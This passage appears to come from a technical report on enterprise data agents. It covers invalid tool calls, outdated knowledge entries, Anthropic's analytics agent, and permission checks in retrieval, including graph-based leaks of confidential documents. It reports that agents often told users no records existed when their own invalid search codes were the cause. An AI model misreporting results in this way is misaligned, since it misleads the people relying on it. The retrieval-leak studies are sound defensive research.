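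It is also unclear how much the typed format mattered, because the full context contained facts that the pasted lists did not, such as which fields are required and which records go inside others. Khan and Farea did not test all of these facts as plain text. In the side test where both agents received the correct specifications, the baseline made 15 invalid writes and the graph agent made three. This suggests that presentation may matter, but the test was small.

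All of these results come from a simulated server that checked calls against the same field names and code lists that the graph contained. The researchers had typed in the code lists by hand because the published service descriptions lacked them. The experiment therefore shows that an agent makes few invalid calls when it receives the server's exact rules, but it doesn't show how often a company's graph would match its live systems.

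### Servers that accept a wrong code

The simulated server rejected invalid codes, but *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial services often do not. In one service for finding people by job, a search for the seniority level `vp` at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` returned none and gave no error. When the researchers wrote the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored that filter and returned 160,884 people.

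The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. One field accepted at least 17 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. None of the models' 88 attempts used an accepted name. Where a field's description listed the accepted values, the models failed to choose one in only 9 of 178 attempts. After the researchers added the list of departments to the tool's schema, all 89 attempts used an accepted name.

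Agents rarely recovered from these failures. The agent tried another value in 11 of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those attempts found anything. In 41% of cases, the agent told the user that no matching records existed.

An incomplete list causes a different problem, because the agent has no reason to suspect that a better code exists. The schema for a car-search service listed only "used" and "new" as vehicle conditions, although the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts, and the service returned ordinary used cars. Adding the missing code to the schema solved this too.

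Few services publish lists of accepted values in a form that software can check. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 fields in public service descriptions, and only 7.5% declared such a list. Many of the others will be free text, which needs no list. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, a company that relays calls to other firms' services, and ran their tests through it. Monid's software, rather than the services it calls, raised nearly all the errors for values that broke a declared rule. This suggests that a company with the right list can catch such mistakes even if it cannot change the service.

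### Building the rules into the tools

Software can also prevent the model from writing an invalid code. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that limits the model's output to text that fits the tool's schema. If the schema lists NB, UB and FO, the model cannot produce an invented code such as NORMAL. OpenAI offers a similar setting, but it supports only part of the schema language.

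This helps only if the tool's schema contains the list. Khan and Farea's agent has one tool for creating every kind of record, so a single schema would have to cover them all. If each kind of record had a separate tool, each tool could have its own fields and codes.

In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) generate such tools from an ontology. Their agent reads chemistry papers and records how researchers made certain cage-shaped molecules. Before it starts, another model reads the ontology and writes a function for each kind of thing the agent may record. Formal rules, such as which units a temperature may have, become typed arguments and checks that run with every call. Written comments, such as advice on what counts as a separate step, become instructions in the tools' descriptions. The agent can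 change the knowledge graph only through these tools.

In one example, a paper gives a temperature as "120 C". The agent calls the temperature tool with the unit "C", and the tool rejects it because the ontology allows only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The error message lists both options, so the agent corrects the unit and tries again. In Khan and Farea's side test, by contrast, the graph agent retried after a rejection in only two of 78 runs. The smaller model and the wording of the error messages may each explain some of the difference.

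Zhou and colleagues switched this feedback off in a test on 30 papers to measure its effect. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent records wrong items or misses right ones. Without the feedback, F1 for the steps of each procedure dropped from 0.843 to 0.572, mainly because the agent recorded fewer complete steps. Scores for the other three kinds of information hardly changed. The checks did little about facts that the agent never tried to record. Every chemical it recorded was correct, but it found only 58% of those it should have recorded.

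Compiled tools apply the rules to every call, while retrieved rules help only if the search finds them and the model follows them. But the tools do not determine which records a request needs. Zhou and colleagues could give their agent a fixed plan because every paper needs the same procedure. Employees ask for many different things, so a company's agent would still need process links or something similar to work out the next step.

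Generating the tools and instructions cost $5.70 in model fees, so a company should be able to afford rebuilding them when it changes a rule, adds an order type or renames a field. The researchers used one ontology and did not change it, so it is unclear whether the rebuilt tools would work as well.

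## Entries that are missed, ignored or out of date

When a company changes a rule, somebody has to revise every entry that mentions it, and the agent then has to find the new version and follow it. Suppose the finance team decides that, from 1 August 2026, churn no longer includes subscriptions that lapse because a payment card has expired. Of the 210 Falcon cancellations in the quarter, 35 were of this kind, so the correct figure is now 175 / 5,000, or 3.5%. The agent emails the managers 4.2% anyway. There are three possible explanations:

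- The agent *missed* the entry. Finance published the new definition, but the search did not return it.
- The agent *ignored* the entry. The new definition was in the prompt, but the agent's query still counted all 210 cancellations.
- The entry was *out of date*. Nobody had revised the definition, and the agent followed the old one correctly.

The email looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If the agent missed the entry, the company needs better search. If the agent ignored it, the company can shorten or reword the entry, or have software apply the rule. If the entry is outdated, the company needs to revise it, since better search would not help and might only return the old definition more reliably.

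### Telling the three apart

A reviewer who has found a wrong answer can trace the cause with three checks:

1. Does the knowledge base contain the rule that applied to the period in question? If it holds only an older rule, the entry is out of date.
2. If the right rule is there, did its text reach the model's prompt? The agent's log shows this. If the text never arrived, the agent missed it.
3. If the text did arrive, does the agent answer correctly when the prompt contains only the question and the rule? If so, other text probably distracted it. If not, the rule may be unclear, or the model may be unable to apply it.

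The check for an outdated entry has to come first, because when an agent finds and follows one, its log shows no fault.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, applied the other two checks to 830 research questions. Six agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which human annotators had marked the ones containing each answer. In 52% to 64% of their errors, five of the agents had retrieved none of the marked documents. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48%. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both right about 69% of the time, but Kimi had found some of the evidence in most of its errors, whereas DeepSeek had usually found none. A company therefore can't judge from accuracy alone whether to work on its search. GPT-4o still failed on about one question in eight when it was given the evidence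 directly.

In *MemTrace* (2026), a test of long-term memory, a simple search could reach the evidence for 279 of 300 hard questions, but the answer was correct for only 59 of them.

### Anthropic's analytics agent

Anthropic's data team faced all of these problems with an agent that answers employees' questions about the business. *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agent handles 95% of such questions, with about 95% accuracy. The team attributes most wrong answers to three causes: choosing the wrong field among many similar ones, relying on outdated information, and failing to find the right entry among what may be millions of fields.

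The team maintains a small set of approved tables and metric definitions so that the agent has fewer similar fields to choose from. Regular maintenance and testing keep the information current, and skill files help the agent find the right entry. Claude never scored above 21% on the company's own test questions without skill files, but with them it consistently scored above 95% overall and around 99% in some subjects.

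These are Anthropic's internal figures about its own product, and it does not publish the questions. The team aims for a score of about 100% and revises the documentation when a test fails, so the high score partly reflects fixes made for those same questions. The team warns that such tests reveal obvious gaps but do not measure how well the live agent performs.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the text of the skill file. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reports Claude Now Handles 95% of Internal Analytics Queries* quotes a data architect, Francesco Mucio, who credits the semantic layer. The skill file contains the instructions for loading that layer, so comparing scores with and without skill files does not show how much each contributes.

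### Where the agent looks first

The agent consults its sources roughly in order of how far the team trusts them:

1. It has to try the semantic layer first. It searches for a suitable metric and for named filters, such as the approved rule for which users to count. Filters that the agent writes itself are the main source of wrong answers.
2. If no metric fits, or the layer cannot generate the query, the agent turns to descriptions of approved tables. Records of which tables feed which others help it avoid tables that the company is retiring.
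3. Past queries come next, but only after the team has condensed them into reference documents and reusable patterns.
4. An index of company documents, roadmaps, decisions and the organisation chart helps the agent interpret phrases like "the Q2 launch".

Agents tend to stop using the semantic layer too early. To discourage this, the skill file lists common excuses, such as "this question needs a join", with a response to each. Agents can still ignore these instructions, so the team also monitors how many queries go through the layer.

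When the layer has no answer, the agent reads a short routing file, which lists about 30 reference documents and the kinds of question each one covers. The agent opens only the documents it needs. For a question about churn, it might open one on subscriptions that explains what one row of each table represents, which rows to exclude and when to use a different table. It can then write its query without searching the whole warehouse.

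Independent tests suggest that the short list matters. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents performed substantially worse when they had to choose which skill files to load, and when the researchers added irrelevant files from a collection of 34,000. But a routing file can also cause an agent to miss an entry. If its line on subscriptions does not mention churn or a similar term, the agent may open the wrong document and find a plausible table there.

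### Thousands of past queries and no gain

Past database queries seem an obvious thing to give such an agent, because each one records how an analyst answered an earlier question. Anthropic tested the idea as follows:

1. The team let the agent search all the SQL behind the company's dashboards, data models and analysts' notebooks, thousands of files in total. It changed nothing else.
2. It checked the transcripts and confirmed that the agent read these files before every answer.
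3. It compared the scores. Accuracy had moved by less than one point.
4. It looked in the files for the answers to questions that the agent had got wrong. About 80% of the time, the answer was there.
5. It checked whether the agent was more likely to correct its mistake when the answer was there. It was not.

The team concluded that the agent had enough access, but the information lacked the structure the agent needed to match a question to the right table and metric. An old query may compute churn correctly without recording which question it answered or whether finance still approves the formula.

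The experiment is good evidence that access to more files is not enough, and weaker evidence that structure is the remedy. The team reports that condensing the queries into reference documents worked, but doesn't publish a controlled comparison of the two approaches. It also doesn't give the score before the change. If that score was already near 95%, there were few wrong answers left to correct.

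The experiment also does not fully separate ignored entries from missed ones. Anthropic writes that the agent saw the information and did not use it. But thousands of files would not fit in one prompt, so the agent could have read several before each answer without opening the one it needed. Settling this would require checking whether the relevant query had reached the prompt for each wrong answer.

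Extra documentation can also make no difference because the agent didn't need it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that context files, which describe a software project to a coding agent, did not generally raise success rates and added more than 20% to costs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit, and attributed this to agents failing tasks because they lacked programming skill rather than knowledge of the project. A coding agent can learn about a project by reading the code and running tests, but an agent can't tell from a table of subscriptions whether finance counts those with expired cards.

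### Reading the preview but not the page

Search tools often return short extracts, so an agent that doesn't open the page can miss the part of an entry that matters. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested this with public facts that had changed since the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When agents answered from extracts alone, 6.4% of answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it.

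That difference could be partly due to which questions the agents chose to read up on, but a second test was more direct. On 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the page was already in the prompt. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, made 16 errors in 49 when it had to find the page, and still made 8 when the page was provided. Returning whole entries is an easy remedy when they are as short as a metric definition, but some models will still ignore part of the text.

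*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for structure. Six models built customer-support agents from more than 10,000 internal documents and chats of an invented airline, then updated the agents through five rounds of policy changes. All the finished agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between them came from how the six models had stored the rules.

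Most failures occurred even though the agent's files contained the rule it needed. When the rule was available, agents that searched the raw files failed about four times in ten, while agents whose builders had condensed the rules into short prompts failed about one time in four. Some of these failures had other causes, such as not asking the customer for a decisive detail. In others, the agent may not have read the rule.

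Pass rates also rose by 9 to 10 points when agents used simple file commands instead of a search index over the same documents. Devanathan and colleagues suggest that the index returned isolated passages without the headings that mark a page as a draft or an archived copy.

### From 95% to 65% in a month

Anthropic's agent scored about 95% on the company's tests at launch and about 65% a month later. The data model had kept changing, but the skill files still described the old version.

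The team then moved the skill files into the same repository as the code that defines the data model. An engineer who changes a table now revises its documentation in the same pull request (a set of changes submitted for review). An automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also change the skill files. According to Anthropic, about 90% of changes to the data model now include a change to a skill file.

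The check can confirm that somebody edited the documentation, but not that the edit is right. It also misses changes that don't reach the code. If the finance team settles the rule on expired cards in a meeting and nobody tells the engineers, the table and its description will agree but both be wrong. Other companies have the same difficulty. *Beyond Document Retrieval* lists keeping outdated descriptions away from the model as an open problem.

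Some old entries have to stay. When Anthropic renames a product, the old name can remain in the data, so the skill file includes an instruction to use the new name in the answer and the old one in the database filter. If the old name were deleted from the file as outdated, the query would miss records stored under it.

### Old and new versions side by side

Many companies add a new page without removing the old one. Vector search, which matches text by meaning, cannot reliably tell the two apart because both match the question equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stored successive versions of 892 real facts, such as a cyclist's team before and after a transfer, and asked for the current one. On the test questions, vector search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search 59%.

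Sorting the two closest results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version usually stayed in the top five, where the model could still read it. In one comparison, two systems returned the same first result for every question, but only one also returned old versions lower in its results. When the text had no dates, one model was 29.5 points less accurate with the old versions present, and another was 65.6 points less accurate.

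Overwriting the old entry avoids this, but the software first has to detect that two entries describe the same thing. One method that compared entries by meaning put the current version first 86% of the time when every statement used a person's full name, but 51% of the time when later statements used short forms of the name. A company's software would similarly have to match a new page on "attrition" to the old page on "churn" that it replaces.

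Results from the invented airline also favour rewriting. Agents that kept the raw documents did 11 to 13 points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents with condensed notes, which their builders rewrote at each update. A few old versions did little harm, but success was much less common with many. Among tickets for which the agent had every rule it needed, the success rate was about 70% with few old versions and about a third with six or more.

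Outdated text can do more harm when nothing has replaced it. In another test, Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The agents should have left the field alone or passed the request to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket, sending requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable. Across all tickets, deleting clauses from two rules lowered the pass rate by a median of 15 points.

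### What a freshness note should contain

Putting a date on every entry may not be enough to stop agents from relying on outdated ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy for *Stale-Document Poisoning*. A single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

The researchers then gave four older models the same document and dated the question either before or after the advice changed. The models barely adjusted their answers. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. A useful note on the old churn page would therefore read "applies to periods ending on or before 31 July 2026", rather than just "written in March 2025".

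Dates can even lead a model to use outdated information. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small models a current value from an authoritative source alongside an outdated note. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed the note when it was plainly older, but always did when the researchers made it look as current as possible. Something similar could happen if an employee corrects a spelling mistake on an old page and the system gives the page a new date.

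The newest version is not always the right one either. *BizAgentBench* (2026) gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an incident from when it was in force. Similarly, the old definition of churn remains correct for the quarter that ended on 31 July, and overwriting the old page would remove it. An agent that compares the two quarters needs both definitions, or a decision from finance to recalculate the earlier figure.

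A company can keep both the old and new versions of an entry, each marked with the period it covers, and have software select the right one before passing it to the model. Hu and Ramachandran found that resolving the conflict in advance gave nearly perfect accuracy at every model size they tested. The leading models are far larger than those they tested and may need less help. Still, *STALE* (2026) reports that models can recognise that a memory is outdated and then fail to apply the new one.

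Labels also help when two records disagree. In *Era by Eon*, two sales systems held different amounts for the same deal, and a field on one record named the system the company relied on. Claude Fable 5.1 used this field correctly in all six of its runs, but the other agents did so in only one of their 30 runs. The agents almost never found the right record on the two questions described earlier, which had no such label.

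### Documentation that made results worse

Keeping entries current takes work, and a language model could do much of it. Anthropic's team had a model write metric definitions from raw tables and past queries. The definitions looked plausible but reproduced the ambiguities the team wanted to remove. The agent did worse with them than with a smaller set written by people. The team now lets Claude draft documentation but requires a person to take responsibility for each definition.

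Longer documentation also stopped helping after a certain point, when three revisions in a row made the documents longer and lowered the score. Anthropic gives no figures for either result, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SkillsBench*. On 87 tasks, skill files written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When the agents wrote their own files before starting, they did 8 to 11.5 points worse than with none. Some agents never opened the files they had written, and others followed confidently stated mistakes in them.

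In the same study, compact and standard-length files added 19 to 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added only 0.7. The tasks with long files may have been harder, so length is not necessarily the cause.

Models can write good skill files if the files are tested. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly test and revise its files, with a separate reviewer rejecting weak versions. Agents using these files succeeded on 60.7% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for agents using files written by people. Each task had an automatic check that showed whether a revision had helped. A definition of churn can't be checked this way until finance has decided what to count, which may be why model-written definitions failed at Anthropic.

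### Catching errors before and after they reach users

The stored answer to a test question about live data soon becomes wrong because the data changes. Anthropic's team therefore pins each test to a fixed date or a stable table, or grades the query instead of the number. Tests rerun automatically when a table they depend on changes. The team found that a few dozen tests per subject were enough, and initially required the agent to score about 90% on a subject's tests before releasing it for that subject.

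Pinned tests can detect outdated descriptions of tables, because the agent's queries begin to fail or return different results. They are less useful when the business changes a definition. A test on churn for an earlier quarter would still pass after the August decision, and nobody would learn that the agent was applying the old rule to the new quarter until somebody added a test for that quarter.

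A second agent challenges the assumptions behind each answer before it goes out. This adversarial review raised accuracy by 6% on the company's tests, but used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer. Using a cheaper model for the review lost most of the accuracy gain and saved little time. A reviewer could notice that a query ignores a definition in the prompt, but it would probably approve a query that correctly follows an outdated one.

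Each answer also ends with a note on its source, the latest date in the data and the team responsible. If the note gives the source as a raw table of unknown freshness, the reader knows to check the figure before passing it on. But the date only shows how recent the data is, not whether the definition is current. The Falcon email could truthfully cite the semantic layer and data up to 31 October and still report 4.2%. If the note also gave the period the definition applies to, the managers would have a chance to spot the problem.

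After release, another agent scans employees' messages every few hours for phrases such as "that's the wrong table". It drafts a one-line correction to the documentation and sends it to the person responsible for that subject. The corrections also become new tests.

Anthropic requires a person to approve anything meant for its leadership, and each day it compares the agent's main figures with approved dashboards. It acknowledges that none of its checks fully catches a plausible wrong answer that people use without objecting, and the team writes, "we don't have a robust solution yet". The daily comparison would miss the error in the Falcon email if the dashboard still used the old definition, and the scan of messages would catch it only if one of the nine managers already knew that 4.2% was wrong.

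## Whose permissions a lookup uses

Even a current and correct entry may be one that the person asking has no right to read. Every search and query runs under some identity, and that identity's permissions determine what the agent can find. Organisations have three main options:

- With *pass-through access*, the agent can read only what the person asking may read.
- With a *service account*, the agent has an identity and permissions of its own, and uses them for everyone.
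- With *participant-aware access*, the agent can use a record only if everyone in the conversation may read it.

Pass-through access lets the agent read the records that the person asking may read, and a service account lets it read the records that the account may read. Participant-aware access limits it to records that every participant may read.

### The Falcon request in a shared channel

Suppose the employee asks for Falcon's churn in a channel shared with an account manager and an outside contractor, and the agent posts its answer there. As before, all employees may read the product's figures, but only the account team may read the records of Falcon Logistics. The contractor may read neither.

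| Arrangement | Agent correctly looks up the product | Agent looks up the customer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through access | Posts the figure, and the contractor sees it | The database refuses |
| Service account that can read both | Posts the figure, and the contractor sees it | Posts the customer's figure to all three |
| Participant-aware access | Withholds the figure | Withholds the figure |

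Pass-through access limits what the agent can read based on who asks, but it doesn't control who sees the answer. It blocks the mistaken lookup only because of who asked. If the account manager had asked the same question, the query for Falcon Logistics would have succeeded, and the employee and the contractor would both have read the result.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Position* for the participant-aware rule, under which software checks the permissions of everyone involved before any retrieved text reaches the model. For an email, that includes every recipient, so in the original Falcon request the check would cover the nine managers as well as the employee. If one of them lacks access, the agent needs the employee's explicit consent to use the material, and an agent that sends emails without her review has to leave it out.

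This rule can be very restrictive, because adding a member to a channel can only shrink the set of records the agent can use. The contractor's presence stops two colleagues from getting a figure that both are allowed to read. The agent could avoid this problem by answering the employee in a private message. The rule also has a gap, because someone who joins the channel a month later can usually scroll back and read old answers.

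Bhatt and colleagues do not report testing the rule on lookups. Microsoft has built a related rule for training into a product. Under that rule, a company may give a model trained on its documents only to people who are allowed to read all of those documents.

### Anthropic's agent in Slack

Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, explain that Anthropic chose a service account for the Slack version of its analytics agent so that Slack users would not all need direct credentials for the data warehouse. The drawback is that "everyone who can mention the bot has the bot's data access", because the warehouse does not filter rows by who is asking.

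The team therefore limits what the account can reach:

- The account can read the semantic layer's output and the curated tables behind it. It cannot read raw event data, tables still in preparation or employees' private work areas. If a question needs such data, the agent tells the user instead of guessing.
- The account has no clearance for personal data. Claude scans new columns and flags likely cases, such as email addresses, and a person decides on the label. Software then copies the label to every table derived from that column. The agent can query these tables but cannot read the labelled columns.
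- Only members of the data team add the agent to a channel, because doing so gives everyone in the channel read access to whatever the agent can query.
- Each query carries a label naming the conversation and, where Slack provides it, the person asking. The label doesn't block anything, but it lets the team trace a query afterwards.

Peng and Zhao advise other companies to settle these permissions before writing any code for the agent, because widening access later is much easier than withdrawing it.

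These measures might not protect Falcon Logistics. The churn metric can be split by customer, so the curated tables would have to include each customer's subscriptions. If the agent mistook the product for the customer, it would post the customer's cancellation rate in the channel. Hiding personal data would not prevent this, because a company's cancellation rate is not personal data.

To be safe, the account should have access only to data that every member of every channel may read. In effect, the data team sets up participant-aware access once, by hand. A company could also run several service accounts, each limited to data that every member of one group of channels may read. Peng and Zhao publish no figures on blocked requests or leaks, so it is unclear how well Anthropic's own limits work.

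The agent also searches an internal index of documents and discussions, and companies can let it read key Slack channels for background. Peng and Zhao do not say whose permissions apply to these searches. If one of those channels were private, the agent could repeat something from it in another channel, where people without access to the private one could read it.

A service account suits tasks that an agent runs without a user's request. Anthropic's agent, for example, posts a summary before a weekly meeting and watches for unexpected changes in important figures. With pass-through access, the agent would have no user's permissions to use for these tasks.

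### OpenAI's agent and missing access

OpenAI's data agent uses pass-through access. According to Xu and colleagues, employees can query only the tables they already have permission to use. If an employee lacks access to a table, the agent either tells them or uses another dataset they are allowed to query.

With this arrangement, nobody gains access to a table by asking the agent, and the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of permissions. But falling back to a different table can change the answer. Suppose an analyst has access to a table that includes logged-out users, while a salesperson has access only to a similar table that excludes them. If both ask how many people used ChatGPT last week, they could get different figures without knowing why.

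With each answer, the agent summarises its assumptions and links to the query results, so a careful reader could spot the difference. It would be safer to state at the top of the answer that the agent used a substitute.

OpenAI's agent also works in Slack, and Xu and colleagues do not describe what happens when other members of a channel lack the asker's access. Global memories raise a similar question, because an employee's correction, saved for everyone, could reveal a fact from a restricted table to people who cannot open the table.

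### When the right record is hidden

Permissions can also lead an agent to the wrong meaning of a word. In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, the system hides candidates that the user isn't allowed to see, and the agent can automatically accept a match if it is the only one left. Both rules are sensible, but together they can lead the agent to accept a wrong record when the right one is hidden.

Suppose a new salesperson, not yet on the account team, asks for Falcon's churn and means the customer Falcon Logistics. The customer scores 0.90, and the product also called Falcon scores 0.82. Under the threshold rule described earlier, with a minimum of 0.8 and a margin of 0.2, the agent would ask her which one she means. But the access filter removes the customer first. Only the product is left above the minimum, so the agent reports the product's churn. The filter protects the customer's data, but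 it also leads the agent to give her a wrong answer that she has no reason to doubt.

This is an inference from how the two rules combine, and *Beyond Document Retrieval* does not measure how often the problem occurs. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on duplicate names makes the inference plausible, because even the newest models almost always acted when the search gave no sign of a second match. *Beyond Document Retrieval* also warns of a related problem, in which an agent silently drops the forbidden part of a broader request and returns a plausible but misleading answer.

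Telling the agent about the hidden match would prevent the mistake, but it could also reveal that the record exists. Even a refusal can do this. If an agent replies that it could not retrieve ticketing data, the user learns that such data exists.

The search tool could instead add a note to every result saying that other matches may exist. A note that always appears reveals nothing, but it would also prompt the agent to ask for clarification when a request is already clear. A simpler safeguard is to name the record in every answer, for example "Churn for the Falcon billing tool, PRD-0417". The salesperson would see that this is not her customer, and the agent would not have disclosed anything she isn't allowed to know.

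### Relevance is not authorisation

A search engine ranks entries by how well they match the query, and nothing in that score reflects who may read them. If someone asks why Falcon Logistics is cancelling subscriptions, the best match may well be the account team's confidential notes. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore define a secure search by two conditions. For a query *q* from user *u*, it returns a document *d* only if

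relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy.

They tested what happens without the second condition. Their system held 300 invented documents, split equally between finance, engineering and legal departments, with some overlap in topics. The departments were separate tenants, meaning groups that share a system but must not see each other's data. In 300 probes, a user from one department asked for another department's documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of the probes returned at least one passage the user was not allowed to read, compared with none when the checks were on.

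The high rate shows that relevance ranking alone provides almost no protection. Every probe asked for another department's material, so the rate does not mean that nearly every ordinary request would leak.

The remedy has three parts:

1. When the system stores a document, it adds a label for the owning department, and every passage from the document inherits that label.
2. When a user searches, software checks whether she may use that store at all, then removes any passages she may not read before the model receives them.
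3. These checks run on the company's server instead of in the user's application.

Checks in the application stopped every leak in the experiment too, but a modified application could skip them. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, compared with the three to seven seconds the model took to respond. In a separate test, they also raised the share of relevant passages among the top five from 20% to 43%, because other departments' passages no longer took up places.

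If software searches first and filters by permission afterwards, other departments' passages can fill the list of results before the filter removes them. In Arceo and Narsing's test, recall in the top five results was 100% in a store of 100 passages, 10% in one of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the user would have found almost nothing in the largest store, and an agent might conclude that the company has no entry on the subject. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss.

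*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, also concludes that late checks are much riskier than early ones. It cites a test of row-level security, in which the database itself restricts which rows each user can read. Leakage between tenants fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries, a difference of only about two queries.

### Links that cross a boundary

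If a system follows links from its search results, it also needs to check permissions on the documents it reaches that way. Some systems take the passages that vector search returns, identify the people, suppliers and products they mention, and use a knowledge graph to fetch other passages about them. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that this expansion can bring protected documents into the prompt even when the initial search respected every permission and there is no attacker.

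Suppose the employee asks why Falcon's card payments failed on Tuesday.

1. Vector search returns an engineering page about Falcon, which she may read. The page mentions Northgate, the company that processes the card payments.
2. The software follows a link from the page to the graph's node for Northgate. Several departments mention Northgate, so the node has no owner and no access list.
3. The software follows a second link from Northgate to a confidential legal memo about ending its contract, and adds the memo to the prompt.

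```
(Falcon payments page) --mentions-->     (Northgate)
(Northgate)            --mentioned in--> (Contract memo)
```

Thornton uses four main measures. An item counts as forbidden if it belongs to another tenant or is too sensitive for the user's clearance.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Retrieval Pivot Risk | Share of queries that bring at least one forbidden item into the prompt |
| Leakage@k | Number of forbidden items among the *k* items in the prompt |
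| Amplification Factor | Average Leakage@k with graph expansion, divided by the average with vector search alone |
| Pivot Depth | Fewest links from a starting passage to a forbidden item |

In the example, Leakage@k is 1 and Pivot Depth is 2. If three other queries bring in two, one and no forbidden items, the Retrieval Pivot Risk across all four is 3/4, and the average Leakage@k is (1 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4, or 1.

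The Amplification Factor is harder to interpret. If vector search alone leaks nothing, the calculation would divide by zero, so Thornton uses 0.1 as the smallest allowed denominator. The factor in the example is then 1 / 0.1, or 10, but a minimum of 0.01 would make it 100. Thornton's headline factors of 160 to 194 depend on this choice in the same way, so the underlying average of 16 to 19 forbidden items per query is easier to interpret.

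Thornton tested three collections of documents:

| Collection | Names shared between tenants | Queries that leaked | Average forbidden items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic company documents, four tenants | 40 | 95.4% | 16.0 |
| 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, five departments | 19 | 69.5% | 7.1 |
| 887 sections of annual reports, four industries | 13 | 8.5% | 0.4 |

Vector search alone leaked nothing in any of them, because it filtered by tenant. The figures for the synthetic company come from 350 ordinary questions. The emails and annual reports are real, but Thornton decided which groups counted as tenants and which texts as sensitive, so the rates would differ under other rules.

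Every leak had a Pivot Depth of 2, as in the Northgate example, because these graphs connect passages through the names they share. Graphs with more links between the named things themselves could leak at greater depths.

Removing the obvious shared names would not stop the leaks. Thornton rebuilt the synthetic collection without any deliberately shared names, and 93% of test queries still leaked. The software that built the graph had also created nodes for things like dates and sums of money, which linked unrelated documents.

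The remedy is to check permissions again for every item that the expansion reaches. This removed all leakage in the three collections and added less than a millisecond per query. That result was almost guaranteed, because the check and the leakage measure use the same labels. The amount of permitted material that remained is more informative. In the synthetic company, the average prompt shrank from 110 items to 56, still far more than the 10 that vector search had found.

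Thornton's software ran the check after the expansion. The check removed shared nodes like Northgate, which have no owner, but kept the permitted passages that the software had reached through them. If the software had stopped at every node that failed the check, it would not have got past Northgate, and the employee would have lost those passages too. Thornton suggests labelling each shared name with the tenants that mention it and checking only the passages reached through it, but did not test this.

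The check also relies on correct labels. Thornton found no leakage when up to 5% of the sensitivity labels were wrong at random, but *Protection Is Not One Event* describes such defences as vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are corrupted.

Links can be confidential too. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tried to extract data from graph-based retrieval systems. These systems revealed less of the original text than ordinary retrieval did, but more about which things exist and how they are related. Even learning only that Northgate appears in a legal file could tell the employee something she shouldn't know.

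### Fixed checks and model judgement

The checks described so far run outside the language model and are deterministic, so the same user and record always produce the same decision. In the 21-question test from *Beyond Document Retrieval*, the agent without such checks broke access rules seven times, and the agent with them never did.

Fixed checks need an accurate label on every document, which many companies don't have. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model instead. The model gets a plain-language description of each role and judges whether a question suits the user's role. It later checks the answer in the same way. With this system, a company could change a role by editing a few sentences.

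The researchers tested this with Dungeons & Dragons, in which each character class may cast only certain spells. The knowledge base held 603 spell descriptions, and the system had to block 261 questions and allow 128. With the best of four small models, the system made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a fixed filter that matched the user's role to each spell's labels.

The gap is larger for the more serious error, letting through a forbidden question. The published precision and recall imply that the model-based system let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, compared with about five for the fixed filter. The model-based system also blocked roughly 35 of the 128 permitted questions.

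The test was probably also unfair to the fixed filter. Some of the filter's failures happened because the model that wrote the answers already knew the spells from public text. A model is much less likely to have learned a company's confidential records in training. However, larger models might judge roles better than the small ones in this test. Lorenzo and colleagues chose small models because many companies will not send private documents to an outside provider.

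Much stronger models still make mistakes when they have to control access themselves. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models guard information such as a salary database while several users asked about it, some falsely claiming to have permission. They gave each model a privacy score for how well it withheld protected information and a utility score for how well it served users who had permission.

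| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |

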